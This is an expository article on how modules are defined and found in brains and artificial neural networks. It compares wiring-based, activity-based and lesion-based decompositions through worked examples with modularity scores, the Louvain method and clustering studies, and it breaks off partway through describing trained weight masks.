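# Structural, Functional and Behavioural Modules in Neural Systems, and Why They Do Not Line Up

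## What does it mean to divide a neural system into modules?

A module in a brain or an artificial neural network is a group of elements that depend on each other more than on the rest of the system, by some stated criterion. Researchers look for modules because nobody can follow billions of neurons, or the billions of numbers inside a language model, one at a time. The modules they find depend heavily on the criterion they choose. An anatomist may group neurons by how densely they connect, a physiologist by which are active together, and a neurologist by which abilities a patient loses when they are damaged. The resulting groups need not match.

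The most familiar claims about neural systems combine two of these lists. For example, the claim that a patch of cortex recognises faces, or that a set of units in a language model does addition, assigns a job to a place. Such a claim needs a boundary around the place, a boundary around the job, and some evidence that the two coincide.

### Neurons, weights and activity

A biological neuron takes in signals from many other neurons through synapses, the contact points between cells, and sends out a single stream of brief electrical pulses along its own fibre, the axon. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, a primer for biologists, trace the artificial version back to this picture of many signals in and one signal out. An artificial network consists of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the results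 together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a simple curve:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias and f the curve. A common choice for f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activity. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 1 when its inputs are 1 and 1. When the inputs are 1 and 3, the total is −1 and the output is 0, even though the weights have not changed.

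Weights in an artificial network correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses in a brain. An artificial unit can excite one neighbour and inhibit another, whereas a real neuron, according to Dale's law, has the same chemical action at all its synapses onto other neurons. Signals in brains also run in loops, but only recurrent artificial networks allow this.

A training algorithm sets the network's weights, starting from random values. For each batch of examples, it calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The designer chooses how to arrange the units and how to measure the error, but in an ordinary network no step assigns a role to a particular unit. Kriegeskorte and Golan point out that for any set of weights, many other sets compute the same overall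 function. The simplest way to produce one is to swap two units in a layer along with all their connections.

The pattern of connections in a neural system can differ from its pattern of activity. A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activity changes with every input. Synapses in a brain keep changing, but mostly much more slowly than the pulses that cross them. Even a large weight has no effect on the output when the sending unit is off, because the connection has no signal to carry. A wiring diagram therefore shows where signals can travel, but not which connections are carrying them at a given time.

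Neuroscientists can record the activity of many neurons, but they typically cannot measure the effective strengths of the connections between them. In an artificial network they can measure both, and *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) uses both. In its simplest model, each unit in a middle layer has a list of weights from the inputs and a list of weights to the outputs. An investigator can search these lists for groups of similar units with the same methods used on recordings of activity.

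### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The general idea of a module owes much to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he observed that many complex systems consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the parts of other subsystems. He called a system decomposable if the interactions between subsystems are negligible, and nearly decomposable if they are weak but not negligible.

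He illustrates this with a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles barely insulate. At the start, the temperature differs widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot from each other. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Each subsystem thus behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the cubicles have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperature.

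We can write the same arrangement as a table in which the entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is zero if the two share no wall, large if they share a partition within a room, and small if the wall of a room separates them. If we list the cubicles room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is below some small number, which Simon wrote as ε.

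The boundaries between modules therefore depend partly on the choice of ε. In Simon's chemical example, the elements are atomic nuclei and the numbers are the strengths of the bonds between them. An ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides the material into molecules, while a much lower threshold would group molecules together. Modularity in this sense comes in degrees and at several scales, so anyone who reports a module should also report the threshold.

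In most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly also sit close together, so an observer can pick out a cell's organelles by eye. Social groups are identified instead by who talks to whom. Simon noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow very specific, strong interactions at great distances. A region with a visible edge on the surface of the brain is therefore not necessarily a module by its connections.

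Applying the building example to neural networks also calls for caution, because the building's heat-flow coefficients never change. The table that describes the walls therefore determines how the temperatures will change. In a neural network, the influence of one unit on another depends on the current activity of both. Blocks in the table of weights are a good reason to expect blocks in the activity, but they don't guarantee them, especially when outside signals drive several blocks at once.

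Recent definitions stay close to Simon's. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) calls a system modular if its subsystems have strong internal connections and weak connections to each other. Salatiello adds that the modules in a typical modular system are also specialised, exchange information sparingly, and work largely independently. These added properties mostly concern what the modules do. The claim that they usually accompany this pattern of connections is substantial and needs to be checked case by case.

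In artificial networks, some modules exist by design. Salatiello counts the layers of a deep network as modules, along with the "experts" in some language models, which are sub-networks that a routing step selects for each input. Other modules emerge during training. Even for layers and experts, the network's design doesn't specify what each one learns to do.

### Fodor's stricter module

Psychologists and philosophers often use "module" in a much more demanding sense, which comes from Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine features Fodor listed for a modular mental system. It handles a narrow subject matter, switches on whether or not the person wants it to, works fast, keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness and delivers fairly simple outputs. It also has a fixed neural architecture,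 breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. Fodor treated the ninth feature, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently pointing arrowheads look unequal even to a person who has just measured them.

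For Fodor, a system counts as a module if it has most of these features "to some interesting extent". This is still a much stricter standard than Simon's. A nearly decomposable part need not be fast or innate, and Simon's criterion concerns how strongly parts interact, whereas encapsulation concerns which information can enter a part. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but belief formation was not, because almost anything a person knows can bear on what else to believe.

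Later writers relaxed the requirements. The philosopher Peter Carruthers dropped encapsulation in Fodor's sense, and H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. People using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the mind is modular while agreeing on every observation. Fodor's list also has a drawback when comparing ways of dividing a brain, because it combines fixed circuitry, characteristic breakdowns and a narrow subject matter. If a system fits the list well, divisions based on anatomy, damage and computation already roughly match, whereas the weaker definition does not assume that they do.

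### Three decompositions and two senses of "function"

A *structural decomposition* divides a system by its physical connections, anatomy or weights. One widely used measure is the modularity score, the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Simon's point about distance shows that structural decompositions of the same system can differ, because grouping neurons by position can produce different modules from grouping them by connections.

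A *functional decomposition* divides a system by what its parts compute or contribute, using evidence from their activity or from interventions on it. Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, distinguish two senses of "function". A part's activity-function is the activity it shows, while its use-function is its contribution to the working of the whole organism. (They set aside a historical sense, the effect for which natural selection favoured the part.) For example, if a cluster of neurons fires in a steady beat, producing that beat is its activity-function. Its use-function might be to pace breathing in one animal and swimming strokes in another, or the cluster might have no use-function if nothing downstream responds to the beat.

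The two senses call for different evidence. A recording can show that a part is active in a certain pattern, but an experimenter normally has to interfere with that pattern to learn whether the rest of the system needs it. Jaeger and Monk describe a famous success of this approach in genetics, in which researchers mutated fruit fly genes and sorted them by the kind of defect each mutation produced in the embryo's segments. The resulting classes later turned out to match the layers in which the genes regulate each other, so divisions by different criteria do sometimes agree. Even in this case, the researchers learned from the mutations which parts were necessary, but not how they work together.

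Jaeger and Monk also argue that structure constrains function but does not determine it. Even simple networks can usually behave in more than one way, and adding or removing a single connection can change the whole range of behaviours available to a subnetwork. Some networks that perform several functions show no structural modules. Jaeger and Monk propose dividing the system's activity directly, into what they call dynamical modules. Their examples come from genes and metabolism, but neurons also interact nonlinearly and through feedback, and these features make it hard to infer behaviour from a wiring diagram.

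A *behavioural decomposition* can divide either a system's behaviour or its parts. An observer may divide what the system does into units, as when a biologist cuts a film of a mouse into bouts of walking, grooming and rearing, without mentioning the brain. Or an experimenter may group the system's parts by which behaviours fail without them. This is tested by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part's activity, and is usually called a lesion when done in brains. Ablation can also support a functional decomposition, but that groups parts by what they contribute, while a behavioural decomposition groups them by which behaviours fail. Two parts that make quite different contributions to reading aloud are therefore in the same behavioural group if the loss of either one abolishes reading aloud.

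Neurologists have traditionally prized the double dissociation as evidence. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs function A but spares B, while damage to another part does the reverse. For example, one patient might lose the ability to recognise faces but still see motion, while another can no longer see motion but still recognises faces. Researchers disagree on how much such a pair of cases proves about the underlying parts.

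The *substrate* of a function is the set of physical elements that implement it, which may be neurons, weights or directions of activity. *Specialisation* is the degree to which a part serves one function and not others. A function's substrate can be spread across several structural modules, any of which may also serve other functions.

### Six units, divided three ways

An invented network of six units shows how the divisions can differ. Units 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle of links, as do units 4, 5 and 6, and one more link, between 3 and 4, joins the triangles. Six of the seven links lie inside a triangle, so dividing the network by its wiring gives the groups {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. The groups correspond to two of Simon's rooms, and the link between 3 and 4 to a thin spot in the wall between them.

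Suppose the activity of units 1 and 4 rises and falls together, as does that of units 2 and 5, and of units 3 and 6. Grouping the units by activity then gives the modules {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}. The units in a pair don't have to be linked to each other, because both could be driven by the same outside signal.

Finally, suppose the network performs three tasks. Removing unit 1 or unit 2 ruins only the first task. Removing unit 3 or unit 4 ruins only the second, perhaps because that task requires a signal to cross the bridge between the triangles. Removing unit 5 or unit 6 ruins only the third. Lesions therefore divide the units into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, and any two of these groups form a double dissociation.

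To say how far two groupings agree takes a number, and a common choice is the adjusted Rand index. It measures agreement between two groupings of the same items, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, set out the calculation, which runs over pairs of items. Six units make 15 pairs. Two groupings agree about a pair if both put it together or both keep it apart, and the plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree. The adjusted index then corrects for chance:

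adjusted Rand index = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The expected Rand index is the average over random groupings that keep the group sizes the same. For wiring against activity, no pair is together in both groupings and six pairs are apart in both, so the Rand index is 6/15, or 0.40. Wiring puts 6 of the 15 pairs together and activity puts 3 together. By chance, a pair would be together in both groupings with probability 6/15 × 3/15 = 0.08, and apart in both with probability 9/15 × 12/15 = 0.48. The expected index is therefore 0.56, and the adjusted index is (0.40 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or −0.36.

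| Comparison | Pairs together in both | Pairs apart in both | Rand index | Expected by chance | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring and activity | 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.36 |
| Wiring and lesions | 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Activity and lesions | 0 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |

A negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. The last row of the table shows why the correction is useful. The activity and lesion groupings have no pair in common, yet their plain Rand index is 0.60, which could be mistaken for fair agreement.

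The index of 0.24 between wiring and lesions is the highest possible here, but it is also the most common result under random pairing, so it is no evidence that the lesion groups follow the wiring. The index could not reach 1 because two groups of three cannot coincide with three groups of two. Of the 15 ways to divide six units into pairs, nine put two pairs inside the triangles and score 0.24, and the other six put none there and score −0.36. In larger networks, an investigator can compare the observed value with the values from many random shuffles to see whether it exceeds what chance would produce.

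The example shows only that disagreement is possible, because its activity and lesion effects are assumed rather than measured. One could equally assume that both follow the triangles, and then all three indices would equal 1.

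## How are modules found from wiring?

Two triangles in a drawing of six units are easy to see, but finding modules in a brain or a trained network takes an algorithm. Investigators first turn the wiring into a graph, then choose a score for possible groupings and search for a grouping that scores well. Their choices can change which modules they find.

### From wiring to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by links, and each link can have a number for its strength. A connectome, which is a map of the connections in a nervous system, becomes a graph once researchers choose what counts as a node. In detailed maps the nodes are single neurons, and the strength of a link might be the number of synapses between two of them. In maps made from scans of living people, the nodes are usually whole brain regions, and the strength is an estimate of how heavily nerve fibres connect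 them.

A graph of brain regions already contains a structural decomposition, because someone had to draw the regions. Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2021), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, note that researchers need such boundaries before they can study what connects to what. They trace one atlas common in brain imaging back to the Brodmann areas, an old division of the cortex by tissue structure. If a region wrongly combines two groups of neurons with different connections, no later analysis of that graph can separate them.

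An artificial network's weights come as tables, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) converts these tables into a graph. Every unit becomes a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and the strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight. A weight of −2 therefore gives the same link as a weight of 2. The graph also omits the biases and the direction in which signals travel.

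### The modularity score Q

The most widely used score is Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It adds up one term for each group:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here L is the number of links inside the group and m is the number in the whole network. A unit's degree is the number of links attached to it, and d is the sum of the degrees in the group. L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group, and (d/2m)² is the share expected by chance. The m links have 2m ends, d of which belong to the group, so if all the ends were rejoined at random, both ends of a link would land in the group with probability of about (d/2m)². If links vary in strength, sums of strengths replace the counts.

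The six-unit network has seven links, so m = 7. Each triangle has three internal links and a total degree of 7, because its bridge unit has three links and the other two units have two each. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, and Q is 0.36. The activity grouping has no internal links, so only the subtracted terms remain.

| Grouping | Links inside each group | Total degree of each group | Q |
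|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} | 3, 3 | 7, 7 | 0.36 |
| Lesions: {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 6, 4 | 0.08 |
| Activity: {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6} | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 5 | −0.34 |

A single group containing the whole network always has a Q of 0. Fortunato and Barthélemy report in *Resolution limit in community detection* that people usually read a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules, but they warn that the value means little by itself, because random graphs can also score high through chance fluctuations. A network's Q should therefore be compared with that of random graphs of the same size. The highest possible Q also rises with the number of links, m, and is roughly 1 − 2/√m in a large connected network. That is 0.80 for 100 links and 0.98 for 10,000, so it is risky to call one brain more modular than another just because its Q is higher.

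### Searching for the best grouping: Louvain

The number of possible groupings grows so fast with network size that nobody can score them all. In *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) proposed a shortcut that became one of the standard tools. Their 2023 retrospective of the same title dates the name "Louvain method" to a 2009 article.

The algorithm starts with every unit in a group of its own. It takes the units one at a time, works out how much Q would rise if the unit joined the group of each of its neighbours, and makes the best move, provided the gain is positive. For a unit with k links, of which k′ lead to a group of total degree d, the definition of Q gives

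gain = k′/m − k·d/(2m²)

Suppose the algorithm goes through the six units in numerical order. Moving unit 1 in with unit 2 raises Q by 1/7 − (2 × 2)/98 = 0.10, compared with 0.08 for unit 3, so units 1 and 2 form a group. Unit 2 does not move. Unit 3 joins them for a gain of 0.16, since joining unit 4 would gain only 0.05. Moving unit 4 into the group of units 1, 2 and 3 would lower Q by 0.07. Joining unit 5 or unit 6 would gain 0.08 either way, and a tie-breaking rule might pair it with unit 5. But Q is higher when unit 5 is grouped with unit 6 instead, so the algorithm then moves unit 5 and leaves unit 4 alone. On the second sweep, unit 4 joins units 5 and 6 for a gain of 0.16, and a third sweep changes nothing.

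The algorithm then collapses each group into a single node, adds up the links between groups, and starts again on the smaller graph. In this example, the smaller graph has two nodes. Merging them would lower Q from 0.36 to 0, so the algorithm stops and keeps the two triangles as separate groups.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the units, and no step guarantees the best grouping overall. Blondel and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the order made little difference to the final Q. (Two groupings can have nearly the same Q and still put many units in different places, so this is weaker reassurance than it sounds.)

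They also ran the method on the call records of 2.6 million Belgian mobile phone customers, giving the algorithm only the calls. In all but one of the 36 groups with more than 10,000 members, over 85 per cent of the members spoke the same language. Structural modules can thus closely match a property that the search never used, but whether this is true of neurons has to be tested separately.

### Choices that change the answer

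Because of how Q defines "chance", the division with the highest Q can combine groups that should be separate modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 cliques, each made of five units with every possible link among them, and each joined to the next by a single link. Each clique should be its own module, but Q is 0.876 for the 30 separate cliques and 0.888 for 15 pairs of neighbouring cliques, so a search for the highest Q merges them.

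Each clique has a total degree of 22 and the ring has 330 links, so under the random model the expected number of links between any two cliques is 22 × 22/660 = 0.73. Neighbouring cliques are joined by one link, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. If the ring had only 20 cliques, the expected number would be 1.1 and merging neighbours would lower Q, even though the cliques themselves would be the same.

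This is the resolution limit. Suppose two groups are joined by one link, and each has one more link to the rest of the network. They tend to merge if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links, or about 700 in a graph of a million links. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, adds that Q is extremely sensitive to individual connections. This is a problem for connectomes, where a single link may be a measurement error.

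*An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks* (2022) traces the limit to the random model's assumption that any node can link to any other. A layered network breaks this assumption because its units link only to adjacent layers, so a random model that ignores the layers predicts links where none can exist. Distance has a similar effect in brains, since long fibres use more resources and neighbours are more likely to connect. A random model that accounts for distance would give a different baseline, and possibly different modules.

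One common repair multiplies the chance term in Q by an adjustable number, the resolution parameter. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that low settings merge small groups and high settings split large ones. In test networks whose groups varied widely in size, no setting recovered the planted groups, even where other methods found them easily. Another repair replaces Q with a different score, such as the Constant Potts Model, which compares the density of links in a group with a fixed threshold. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof that this model is free of the resolution limit in a formal sense, meaning that the best groups stay the best when one looks at only part of the network. The investigator must still choose the threshold, as with Simon's ε.

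Louvain partly addresses this problem because it keeps the grouping from every round. On the ring, its first round finds the 30 cliques and its second merges them into pairs. Blondel and colleagues suggest that such intermediate groupings may be meaningful, as they would be in a system with modules inside modules. But the algorithm does not determine which level matters.

The sign of a link raises a different problem. Two units that strongly inhibit each other depend on each other, which is a reason to group them under the broad definition of a module, and taking the absolute values of the weights does so. But someone looking for units that tend to be active together would want to keep them apart. If the signs are kept, positive and negative weights can cancel in a unit's total degree, and Q's chance term then stops making sense. Directed versions of Q count incoming and outgoing links separately,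 so they distinguish a unit that only sends signals from one that only receives them.

### Network motifs and Markov blankets

Some structural criteria are based on small wiring patterns rather than dense groups. Jaeger and Monk describe a network motif as a small pattern of connections that occurs more often than it would in random graphs. One example is a unit that drives a second unit both directly and through a third. Counting motifs shows which wiring patterns are unusually common in a network, but it doesn't sort the units into separate parts, because one unit can belong to many copies of a pattern.

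A Markov blanket draws the boundary by statistics. It is a set of variables b that separates the inside of a part, μ, from everything outside, η. Once b is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

If activity in the six-unit network depended only on the links, unit 3 would be a blanket between {1,2} and {4,5,6}, and unit 4 would also be one between {1,2,3} and {5,6}. Hipólito and colleagues apply the idea to single neurons, columns of cortex and whole networks, and conclude that no scale is privileged. They stress that a blanket need not be a physical boundary such as a cell membrane. The blanket is therefore only partly a structural criterion, since it depends on how the parts influence each other as well as on which parts touch.

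### Clusters in trained weights

Filan and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces modules that nobody designed. Instead of Q, they used a score called the normalised cut, or n-cut. They divided the total strength of the links leaving each group by the total degree of its members, then added up the results. Low values mean clear clusters. The two triangles in the six-unit network score 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29, while the activity grouping scores 3, the maximum for three groups.

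They used spectral clustering to find a good grouping. The algorithm uses the graph to give each unit a few coordinates, so that strongly linked units lie close together, and then groups nearby points. The investigator chooses the number of groups, here 12, so the n-cut could range from 0 to 12. As a baseline, they shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustered each shuffled network. Shuffling keeps the layers and the mix of large and small weights, and changes only which connections have which weights.

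The simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to classify images of handwritten digits or clothing. Most of the experiments also included pruning, which here meant deleting weights until 90 per cent were gone. Many used dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Some results for digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and the large photograph collection ImageNet:

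| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of its shuffles | More clustered than the shuffles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 networks |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, dropout, pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, not pruned | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | yes (one network) |
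| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | yes (one network) |

(Convolutional networks, which include VGG, ResNet and Inception, slide small filters across an image. Their nodes in the graph are channels, each of which holds the output of one filter.)

All six ImageNet models that Filan and colleagues tested were more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. Most of the small convolutional networks and most of the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were not. Even the positive results are modest. The share of link strength that crosses between clusters, which is roughly the n-cut divided by 12, is 70 per cent for the network in the first row and 77 per cent for its shuffles. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems true of these too.

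Learning seems to produce the clusters in the simple networks. Training on images of random noise with random labels produced clusters when there were few enough images to memorise, but produced no more clustering than shuffling did when there were too many.

It is much less clear whether the clusters do separate jobs. Filan and colleagues trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, a task that calls for processing each half separately. Compared with their shuffled copies, these networks were more clustered than networks that saw two examples of the same digit. But training on a mixture of two unrelated image sets, digits and vertical lines, did not produce more clustering than training on either set alone. The results also depended on the number of groups, and when the networks were divided into 2 groups instead of 12, none of the pruned simple networks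 was significantly clustered.

These networks were image classifiers, much smaller than current language models, so the results may not apply to those models. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) tried grouping units by their weights and by their gradients (how the error responds to small changes), and found that neither helped with modularity across clusters.

### Built-in and emergent modules

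Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut in the table, and Filan and colleagues think its modular design is the likely reason. Shuffling the weights within each layer supports this explanation, because it preserves the design and barely changes the n-cut. The arrangement that training produced within the layers therefore accounts for very little of the clustering. Without such a baseline, clusters found in a network's weights may only reflect how the network was designed.

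Besides layers and experts, transformer language models have built-in modules called attention heads. These are parallel blocks within a layer, and each selects which earlier words to draw information from. Salatiello distinguishes two ways of routing inputs to experts. Hard routing switches each expert on or off, while soft routing keeps all of them active to varying degrees, so every expert contributes to every output even though the design separates them.

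Salatiello counts induction heads as emergent. The design fixes the boundary of each head, but the head learns during training to spot a repeated sequence and continue it. In a stricter sense, emergent modules also get their boundaries from training, as the clusters of Filan and colleagues do. Some methods fall in between. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* describes one called MoEfication, which sorts the units of a trained language model into experts and then runs only some of the experts for each input.

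Designers can also choose starting weights that encourage modules. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, strengthened the links between units with the same tag, weakened the rest, and then trained as usual. After pruning, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with an ordinary start. The two groups had almost the same accuracy on new digits, at 98.3 and 98.4 per cent. Networks can therefore do the same task equally well with quite different degrees of structural modularity, and designers may be able to get clearer modules with little loss of accuracy. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

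### Does Q measure the right thing in a trained network?

In *Selection Theorems*, a sequence of posts written with two collaborators on a forum for AI alignment research, CallumMcDougall (2022) objects to finding modules from wiring at all. The objection is that a neural network is not a weighted graph, and every way of turning it into one is somewhat arbitrary. On this view, what should matter is how much information the parts exchange, and weights are a poor measure of that. A unit that stays off transmits nothing, however large its outgoing weights, and two strong connections can cancel each other out. A bias can also determine whether a unit is ever active, but the usual graphs leave biases out.

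Mutual information, the obvious alternative, is the number of bits that the activity of one part reveals about the activity of another. It can be high even when the parts don't communicate. For example, a network might count the ducks in a picture and, by a separate route, the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts rise and fall together, and the routes have high mutual information even though neither sends anything to the other. Subtracting the information that both parts share with the input doesn't help, because in an ordinary trained network the input determines all the activity. The subtraction therefore leaves nothing, even where one part uses the other's result.

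CallumMcDougall and collaborators therefore proposed setting the activity of part B to values it normally takes, chosen without regard to the current input, and measuring how much part C changes. In the duck example, C would correctly show no change. They offered no proof and had tried the measure only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. They were also unsure how to extend it across several layers, how many modules to look for, and whether single neurons were the right units to group.

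Their objection to weight graphs is sound, but it shows only that Q can mislead, not how often it does so in real networks, where they hoped it would track the modularity they cared about. Their proposed remedy, a measure based on interventions, does not give a structural decomposition in the sense used here, because it divides the network by what its parts do to each other on a given set of inputs. (The same is true of graphs that link a language model's skills to the parts that pruning shows they need.) Such a measure cannot be used to test whether wiring and function agree, because it already depends on function.

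### The same wiring, different behaviour

Better measurement of the links would remove some of these difficulties. Jaeger and Monk accept that a full quantitative account of the interactions could in theory settle which of a network's possible behaviours occurs. They add that a subnetwork's behaviour also depends on its boundary conditions, meaning the signals it receives from outside, which are not part of its own wiring.

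The problem appears even in a single unit. Suppose it has two inputs that are either 0 or 1, a weight of 1 on each, and an activation function that turns negative totals into zero. With a bias of −0.5, the unit is active when either input is on. With a bias of −1.5, it is active only when both are on. If the bias is 0 and the second weight is −1, it is active only when the first input is on and the second is off. All three units look identical in the graph that Filan and colleagues build. In a brain, a steady signal from elsewhere could act as the bias, and changing that signal would switch the same neuron, with the same synapses, between the first two functions.

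## How are modules found from activity and computation?

Because the same wiring can support different behaviour, many researchers look for modules in what the units do. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* describes functional modules as detectable only in the behaviour of a subset of neurons. It gives the example of a network whose units output zero when their total input is negative. In such a network, whole regions of a layer can switch off for some inputs but not others.

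Some methods need only recordings of activity. Others require removing weights and retesting the network, or knowing the equations that govern how its activity changes over time.

### Co-activation and selectivity

The simplest method is to group units whose activity rises and falls together. Biologists do the same with genes, and Jaeger and Monk note that genes with correlated activity tend to contribute to the same use-function. But correlation detects only linear relationships. Suppose units A and B switch on and off independently, each on half the time, and unit C is on when exactly one of them is on. C depends entirely on A and B, yet its correlation with each is zero, so this method would put all three in separate groups.

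A second method compares a unit's involvement in different tasks. The experimenter takes the unit's activity, free of noise, for every stimulus in task A and calculates its variance, TV_A, then does the same for task B. The fractional task variance is

FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B)

The FTV runs from 1, for a unit whose activity varies only in task A, to −1, for one whose activity varies only in task B. Suppose four stimuli produce activities of 0, 2, 4 and 2 in task A, and 1, 2, 3 and 2 in task B. The variances are 2 and 0.5, so the FTV is (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6.

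The measure depends on how much a unit's activity varies across stimuli, not on how high the activity is. If the unit's activity in task B were 5 for every stimulus, TV_B would be 0 and the FTV would be 1, even if task B depended on that constant signal.

Yang and colleagues introduced the measure in 2019 to study a single recurrent network of 256 units trained on 20 tasks. The tasks resembled those neuroscientists give to monkeys, such as responding in the direction of a remembered stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. An extra input indicated which task to perform. The researchers grouped the units by their variances across the 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters, each involved in its own subset of tasks.

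In two of the tasks, the network received two kinds of stimulus and had to judge one while ignoring the other. The units' FTV values for this pair of tasks had peaks near 1, −1 and 0. Silencing the units near 1 made the network fail the first task but did not impair the others, and silencing those near −1 did the same to the second task. Silencing the units near 0 impaired every decision task. The first two groups selected the relevant stimulus, and the third was critical for the decision itself. Selectivity was therefore a good guide to what each group contributed in this network.

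Units in the same cluster could have quite different incoming and outgoing weights, because they preferred different stimulus directions. A search for units with similar weights might not have found these clusters.

### The effect of the activation function

Yang and colleagues then trained 256 versions of the network, which differed in their activation function (the curve applied to each unit's total), type of recurrent connection, starting weights and penalties on large weights or high activity. The activation function had by far the largest effect on the number of clusters. Over 80 per cent of the networks whose curve has no upper limit had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those whose curve levels off had only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm allowed. Networks that had learned the same 20 tasks could therefore look highly modular or hardly modular.

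In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) repeated the comparison on 11 of the tasks. They used two activation functions, softplus, which is smooth, never negative and has no upper limit, and tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. For two tasks with no computation in common, 74 per cent of the softplus units were specialised for one task, compared with 30 per cent of the tanh units. Ablating the specialised units produced a double dissociation in the softplus networks. In the tanh networks, it damaged performance on other tasks so much that it obscured any selective effect.

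The tanh networks may still have modules of another kind. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that their tanh networks grouped the tasks in much the same way as their other networks, but that the groups did not line up with single units. Saha and colleagues later separated the two tasks in such networks by ablating subspaces instead of units. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that a network needs to use separate directions of activity for computations that might interfere with each other. If activity can never be negative and training penalises high activity, the easiest way to do this is to give each computation its own units.

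That explanation fits softplus and tanh, but it less clearly fits rectified tanh, which is never negative yet mostly gave only two clusters in Yang and colleagues' networks. Whatever the full reason, failing to find selective units is weak evidence that a network has no functional modules.

Selectivity can also mislead because a unit may vary strongly during a task that doesn't need it, so researchers who use FTV often add lesions. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, for example, researchers calculated FTV for each pair of tasks in 20 networks, then clamped the activity of each cluster in one representative network to zero for entire trials. They measured how often the network completed a trial separately from how often it chose correctly on completed trials. Otherwise, a cluster needed to respond at all could be mistaken for one that compares the options.

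### Trained weight masks

A mask assigns a one to each weight to keep and a zero to each weight to remove. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used masks to find the part of a trained network responsible for a chosen subtask. They masked weights rather than units because a unit can simply pass signals along, and two computations may pass through the same unit but use different weights.

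The procedure starts with a network that already performs the whole task, and its weights stay frozen from then on. Each weight gets an adjustable score l, which sets the probability p of keeping it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

Every p starts at 0.9. The algorithm draws random masks from these probabilities, multiplies the weights by them, and runs the masked network on examples of the subtask alone. It then adjusts the scores to reduce

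error on the subtask + α × (sum of all the scores)

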